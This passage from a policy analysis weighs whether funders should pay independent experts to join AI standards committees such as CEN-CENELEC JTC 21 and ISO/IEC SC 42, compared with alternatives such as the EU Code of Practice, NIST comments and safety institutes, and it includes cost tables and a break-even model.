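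This claim is therefore weak for JTC 21 and somewhat stronger for SC 42. It would become much stronger if the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models. *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* requires the Commission to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Act's advisory forum before making such a request. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a nonprofit, as one of its two chairs. A safety nonprofit could therefore try to influence the contents of a future request without sending anyone to JTC 21.

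### Would the standards be worse without independent participants?

Cihon argued that safety researchers should work on an AI standard only when its topic matters for advanced AI and companies' own incentives might lead them to neglect it. Standards for self-driving cars don't qualify, since no manufacturer wants to endanger its own customers.

Mistakes by hiring software hurt job applicants, who aren't its customers. Frontier models can also harm people who don't use them, for example by helping someone attack a hospital's computers. Companies will probably neglect some of these risks unless another member of the committee raises them.

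JTC 21 already has independent members, and Commission officials check its drafts, so the value of funding another participant depends on what that person would add. A participant who repeats what ANEC and ETUC already say would add very little, but someone who has spent years testing large language models might add a great deal, especially since some of the companies that build the models don't attend.

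Sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum also worried that standards could make things worse. One argued that a developer who wanted to build transformative AI safely would have to go beyond any standard, so complying with "paragraph 23 subsection d" would only distract them. In this view, compliance would slow the most careful companies and let a reckless company get ahead by ignoring the rules. A supporter, who disclosed that they worked on standards, replied that the leading companies would be under public scrutiny and would want to be seen taking part.

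The sceptic's objection is strong against a voluntary standard and weaker against one that supports a law. Any company that sells high-risk AI in the EU will have to meet the Act's requirements, whether or not it uses the harmonised standard, so a reckless company can't opt out of them while selling there. It can still ignore an SC 42 standard, or avoid the Act by selling elsewhere.

Another commenter warned against standardising the wrong solution too early. Researchers still disagree about how to test advanced models, and a committee could easily approve a test that is obsolete a year later. An independent participant might therefore do the most good by keeping a bad test out of a standard, though this would be hard to prove to a funder.

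### Can a funded person change the text?

Participants who help write drafts seem to have real influence, though no public evidence connects an AI safety organisation to a particular requirement. Sceptics can also argue that independent participants spend far fewer hours on standards than industry participants do. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid experts from large technology companies, who spend 80 hours a week on standards, with civil society experts who "struggle to put five hours a week in".

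Funding addresses this problem directly. A dedicated participant who works 1,600 hours a year averages about 31 hours a week. The company expert in the interviewee's example, who has 80 hours a week, would then have about 2.6 times as many hours, down from 16 times. The 80 hours may be an exaggeration, but the gap is surely large.

A more serious difficulty is that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the standards process, by another interviewee's estimate. At the middle estimate of €329,000 for three years, a funder would spend about €165,000 before a new participant reached that point. The 18-month estimate may be too pessimistic, since Eva Marečková contributed a definition almost immediately, but a definition is easier to contribute than a testing procedure that several companies oppose. Hiring somebody who already knows the committee would avoid most of this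 cost.

A funded participant should also choose carefully which subjects to work on. Committees tend to avoid questions about fairness that have no technical answer. In the United States, a common rule of thumb treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of that of the group with the highest rate. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. An expert would therefore have a better chance of persuading SC 42 to require tests for several kinds of bias than to adopt a single definition of fairness.

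### Is money what they lack?

In 2019 Cihon listed four things that people need to influence an international standard: technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of how the institutions work. He wrote that the AI research community already had the expertise and the money but lacked the other two. If that is still true, another grant won't give the community more influence over standards.

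However, it was probably never true of nonprofits. Cihon's "AI research community" included large companies, which could pay for standards work whenever they wanted. Information and institutional knowledge also cost money, because people mostly acquire them by attending meetings for years. Roberts and Ziosi report that several interviewees wanted small, focused and continued grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, and that few such grants exist.

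Public money is already available, though usually in small amounts. StandICT.eu has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That averages about €7,800 each, or 156 hours at €50 an hour. The Commission also says it has given CEN-CENELEC several grants for the AI Act standards. Such grants can pay for subcontracted experts when a committee lacks technical knowledge or has left some groups out. A private funder should therefore ask whether the EU would have paid for the same person, because in that case the private grant adds nothing to the committee.

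Talent may be harder to find than money. Cihon warned funders in a forum comment not to take safety researchers' time lightly. A good researcher who spends three years in JTC 21 can't spend them studying how to control advanced models, and a salary doesn't replace the lost research. People who like committees and know enough about AI are a better choice than brilliant researchers who would hate the work. Gealy's career suggests that such people can come from outside AI research.

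A funder could cheaply test whether money is the main obstacle by advertising a three-year post. If several suitable people apply and none could do the work without a salary, it is. If nobody suitable applies, the funder should pay for training or do something else. Eligibility is rarely an obstacle for individuals, who can usually join a mirror committee, but it is for a nonprofit that wants its own seat.

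### Would the change come in time?

A standard started in January 2027 that takes three years to develop would be ready in January 2030. Some forecasters expect AI to have automated AI research well before then.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly changed its mind about when this will happen. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

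The group had earlier expected slower progress. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches this easier milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

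| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Standard ready in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | At about the same time |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | A year and a half late |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 | At least a year late, if it arrives by then |
| The whole group, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Two to three years late |

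None of these dates would leave companies enough time to adopt the standard and improve their products. Formal reforms won't solve this either. The Commission wants to cut the average time to write a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times. JTC 21's pause on proposals outside the AI Act request would delay a new project on frontier models further.

The November forecast may be wrong. It states that it was published quickly and may contain modelling errors, though these probably would not change its main conclusions. A group that changed its forecast this much in a few months could also change it again. If the superhuman researcher arrived in 2035, a standard finished in 2030 would have five years to take effect. A funder who thought this slower timeline had a 25% chance would still have a reason to fund some long projects.

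The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Governments that did so would need an agreed way to measure a model's capabilities and check that companies were keeping their promises. One supporter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that shared standards could become the basis for international monitoring. Governments might need these standards within months, so having a tested draft ready beforehand would help.

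Timing is much less of a problem for an expert who is already active. iTeh Standards expects the risk management standard in March 2027, and the committee has to resolve the comments before then. With nine months of salary, that expert could influence a text this winter and the start of its revision. The same money would cover only half of the 18 months a newcomer spends learning. The October 2025 emergency measures increase the active expert's advantage.

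### What else could the money buy?

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest alternative, because it covers the models that AI safety funders worry about most. The Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk.

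The Code also affects companies that haven't signed it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the nonprofit research centre GovAI, explains that the Commission uses the Code when judging how non-signatories comply. GovAI found that developers still have considerable freedom in how they test for biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It made nine recommendations to improve the assessments. A standards expert could do this kind of work without waiting for JTC 21, since it involves agreeing on tests, definitions and report formats.

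Research can also help settle what the Code means. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how companies should divide responsibility for managing serious risks. It distinguishes between owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance, and it includes a detailed checklist. A similar report on model testing might take one researcher four months and cost about €37,000, at the middle estimate of €110,000 a year. The AI Office might not use it, but the funder would know within a year whether it had.

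However, outsiders had trouble influencing the Code while it was being written. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written before the final version, nearly 400 organisations took part, but only model developers had their own workshops with the chairs until a late stage. Civil society groups often relied on one or two people to follow everything. At meetings they had to submit questions in advance through an app, and other participants voted on which ones to ask. Between the second and third drafts, the drafters turned some obligations into encouragements and moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of mandatory risks to a list of optional ones.

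Independent participants therefore face powerful companies when the Code is drafted too, but they find out sooner whether they have succeeded. Participants sent their final comments at the end of March 2025, about eight months after the EU published the AI Act. By then JTC 21 had been working on the Commission's request for almost two years.

Enforcement may need money more than drafting does. Uuk describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. A grant for independent testing could help with these checks and would also provide evidence for any later standard.

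In the United States, researchers can influence the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that publishes widely used technical guidance. Written comments are cheap, as three weeks of a researcher's time would cost about €6,000. Tony Barrett and colleagues submitted comments to try to get NIST's framework for managing AI risks to cover catastrophic risks. The framework is voluntary, so any text added because of a comment has legal force only if a law, regulator or contract later relies on it.

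NIST is also piloting "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with a wide range of contributors before handing them to a formal standards committee. Roberts and Ziosi think the pilot could broaden participation and speed up the work. Some of the civil society experts they interviewed were sceptical of such schemes and said that only full participation gives people meaningful influence. They have a point, because the committee can rewrite anything in the draft. Still, a researcher with a month to spare can contribute far more by helping to write a draft than by commenting on one that already has a thousand comments.

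Government AI safety institutes combine official status with technical staff. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three ways they could work together. Institutes from like-minded countries would have plenty of expertise and could respond quickly, but other countries might not accept the results as legitimate. A group as broad as SC 42's membership would have more legitimacy but would be slow and have less expertise. An agreement that included both the US and China would fall in between, and might suit plans for responding to AI incidents.

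Governments already pay the staff of AI safety institutes, so a foundation's money may add little. A government that takes an interest can do a lot. Singapore proposed the SC 42 testing document and hosted the plenary. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* also describes a workshop on the practical use of AI standards for participants from 15 countries. Ties to standards bodies are weaker elsewhere. Roberts and Ziosi found little sign of strong relationships between safety institutes and the formal standards bodies, even though the institutes write detailed guidance on testing models. A nonprofit expert on SC 42 could bring the institutes' testing methods into the committee.

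Direct technical research has no legal force, but standards depend on it. Cihon accepted that a standard for measuring AI systems' abilities couldn't come before the basic research. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities, a committee can't solve the problem by voting on a definition. Developers can also adopt a useful new method as soon as it is published.

| Option | Illustrative cost | Time before it could have an effect | Legal force |
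|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated participant in JTC 21 | €329,000 for three years | Two to five years for a new standard | Presumption of conformity, for high-risk systems only |
| Report on applying the Code of Practice | €37,000 | Months | Indirect, through the AI Office's enforcement |
| Written comments to NIST | €6,000 | Months | None unless a law or contract uses the text |
| One year's work with a safety institute | €110,000 | Months to a year | Depends on the government |
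| One year of technical research | €110,000, plus computing | Immediate to many years | None |

Of these options, only JTC 21 can produce a presumption of conformity. This may justify the cost and the wait for someone mainly worried about high-risk systems. For frontier models, the Code is cheaper and faster, and it has more legal force than any existing standard because no harmonised standard applies to them.

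A funder's choice between research and standards need not be permanent. Cihon suggested writing standards outside the formal committees and transferring them later, as happened with Bell Laboratories' C programming language and Adobe's PDF format, which both became ISO standards. By 2019 ISO and IEC's joint committee had approved more than a hundred documents through a procedure for outside specifications. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this procedure is still slow compared with the pace of AI, and that weaker scrutiny could help companies push through their own texts. The Commission's October 2026 proposal would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions, which would make the approach more attractive in Europe.

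Roberts and Ziosi similarly recommend that formal standards bodies write general procedures for well-understood problems, while faster organisations such as safety institutes and industry groups develop the detailed tests. On this view, a safety funder should spend most of its money on developing tests and only a little on people who can bring finished tests to a standards committee.

### A break-even model

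A simple calculation can show how good the prospects have to be. Suppose:

- **C** is the cost of a dedicated participant for three years.
- **p** is the chance that the participant changes a safety-relevant requirement in time to matter.
- **s** is the share of the developers the funder cares about who then change what they do.
- **V** is what the funder would have to spend on its next-best grants to get the same benefit as if all those developers had changed.

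The grant is better than the alternatives when p × s × V is greater than C. The inputs below are illustrative. The costs come from the earlier budgets, and the other numbers are guesses.

| Input | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | €501,894 | €202,800 |
| Chance of a timely change (p) | 5% | 30% |
| Share of developers affected (s) | 1% | 50% |
| Value if all developers changed (V) | €5 million | €50 million |
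| Expected benefit (p × s × V) | €2,500 | €7.5 million |
| **Benefit per euro spent** | **€0.005** | **€37** |

The chance of a timely change is the chance of changing the requirement multiplied by the chance that the change takes effect soon enough. The pessimistic estimate is 5% (20% × 25%), and the optimistic estimate is 30% (40% × 75%).

The optimistic and pessimistic cases differ by a factor of more than 7,000, so a funder can't use the model to work out what a grant is worth, but can use it to see which guess affects the result most. The next table starts from the optimistic case and changes one input at a time to its pessimistic value.

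| Input changed | Benefit per euro spent |
|---|---|
| None | €37 |
| Cost rises to €501,894 | €15 |
| Chance of a timely change falls to 5% | €6.20 |
| Value falls to €5 million | €3.70 |
| Share of developers affected falls to 1% | €0.74 |

The share of developers the standard affects is the only input that can turn a good grant into a bad one. Cost matters least, although it is the only input a funder can know in advance. A funder would improve the result far more by choosing a standard that the right companies will follow than by negotiating a lower salary.

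This depends on the ranges, and the share has by far the widest because it varies so much between standards. A funder concerned only with frontier models might put the share near 1% for the current AI Act standards, but at 50% for a harmonised standard on general-purpose AI, if the Commission requested one. Participants' skill in meetings can't make up for working on a document that the relevant developers don't have to read.

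In a more moderate case, with a cost of €329,094, a 10% chance of a timely change and a value of €20 million, the grant breaks even if the change affects 16% of developers. For somebody who cares about hiring software, a harmonised standard could easily pass that threshold, since most companies will probably prefer the presumption of conformity to making their own case that they comply. However, many of those companies might already do what the requirement says, and they shouldn't count towards the 16%.

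The model leaves out possible harm. A badly chosen requirement could waste money or distract careful companies, as the forum's sceptics feared, which would make V negative. The model also omits the value of what the participant learns, which could be large if they later work on a standard for general-purpose models.

### One full-time expert, several academics or a support desk

One dedicated participant would cost about €110,000 a year at the middle estimate. Four part-time academics at the French salary would cost about €99,000 a year in total, with free membership, trips to every JTC 21 plenary and 20% for overheads. The money would have to free the academics from teaching or other duties, or they would end up doing the standards work in the evenings.

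Funders could pay for a shared support desk to help independent experts who already have committee seats. One coordinator would track deadlines, compare drafts, help newcomers with the procedure and find specialists to answer technical questions. In a forum comment, Cihon recommended something similar inside AI companies, with dedicated staff who follow the committees and ask researchers for help only when needed. Cihon also suggested that individuals could do the same for the wider AI safety community.

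| | One full-time expert | Four part-time academics | Support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | €110,000 | €99,000 | €110,000 |
| Hours of work | 1,600 | 1,712, including plenaries | 1,600 from the coordinator, plus 228 from specialists |
| Main advantage | Can attend nearly every meeting and become an editor | Brings four kinds of expertise | Makes other experts more effective |
| Main weakness | The work stops if the person leaves | Teaching may clash with meetings | Needs enough experts to support |

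The desk's budget is based on an assumed €80,000 salary and 20% for overheads, which leaves about €11,400 to pay specialists at €50 an hour. If the desk saved 20 experts two hours a week for 40 weeks, it would free 1,600 hours a year, as many as the coordinator worked. Those hours would be worth more than a newcomer's because the experts already know the committee. If the desk helped only five experts, it would have to save each of them eight hours a week to free the same total, which is more than many of them spend on standards.

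Few AI safety researchers sit on these committees today, so a support desk would also need to serve consumer groups, trade unions and independent academics to have enough work. Its coordinator would have to join a committee to see the drafts, which are confidential. However, if the secretariat agreed, the desk could sort comments with an AI model run on its own computer, which few academics could arrange alone.

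The full-time expert is the better choice when a new draft needs an editor, and the academics are better when a draft covers several technical subjects or is about to go to a vote. The desk is worth funding once it would have perhaps 15 or 20 people to support.

Until then, a funder could hire one expert who already knows JTC 21 or SC 42 and have them spend a day a week helping others. That would leave 1,280 hours a year for the expert's own committee work. The contract should let the expert move to the Code of Practice if the committee's work stalls, or to standards for general-purpose models if the Commission finally requests them.
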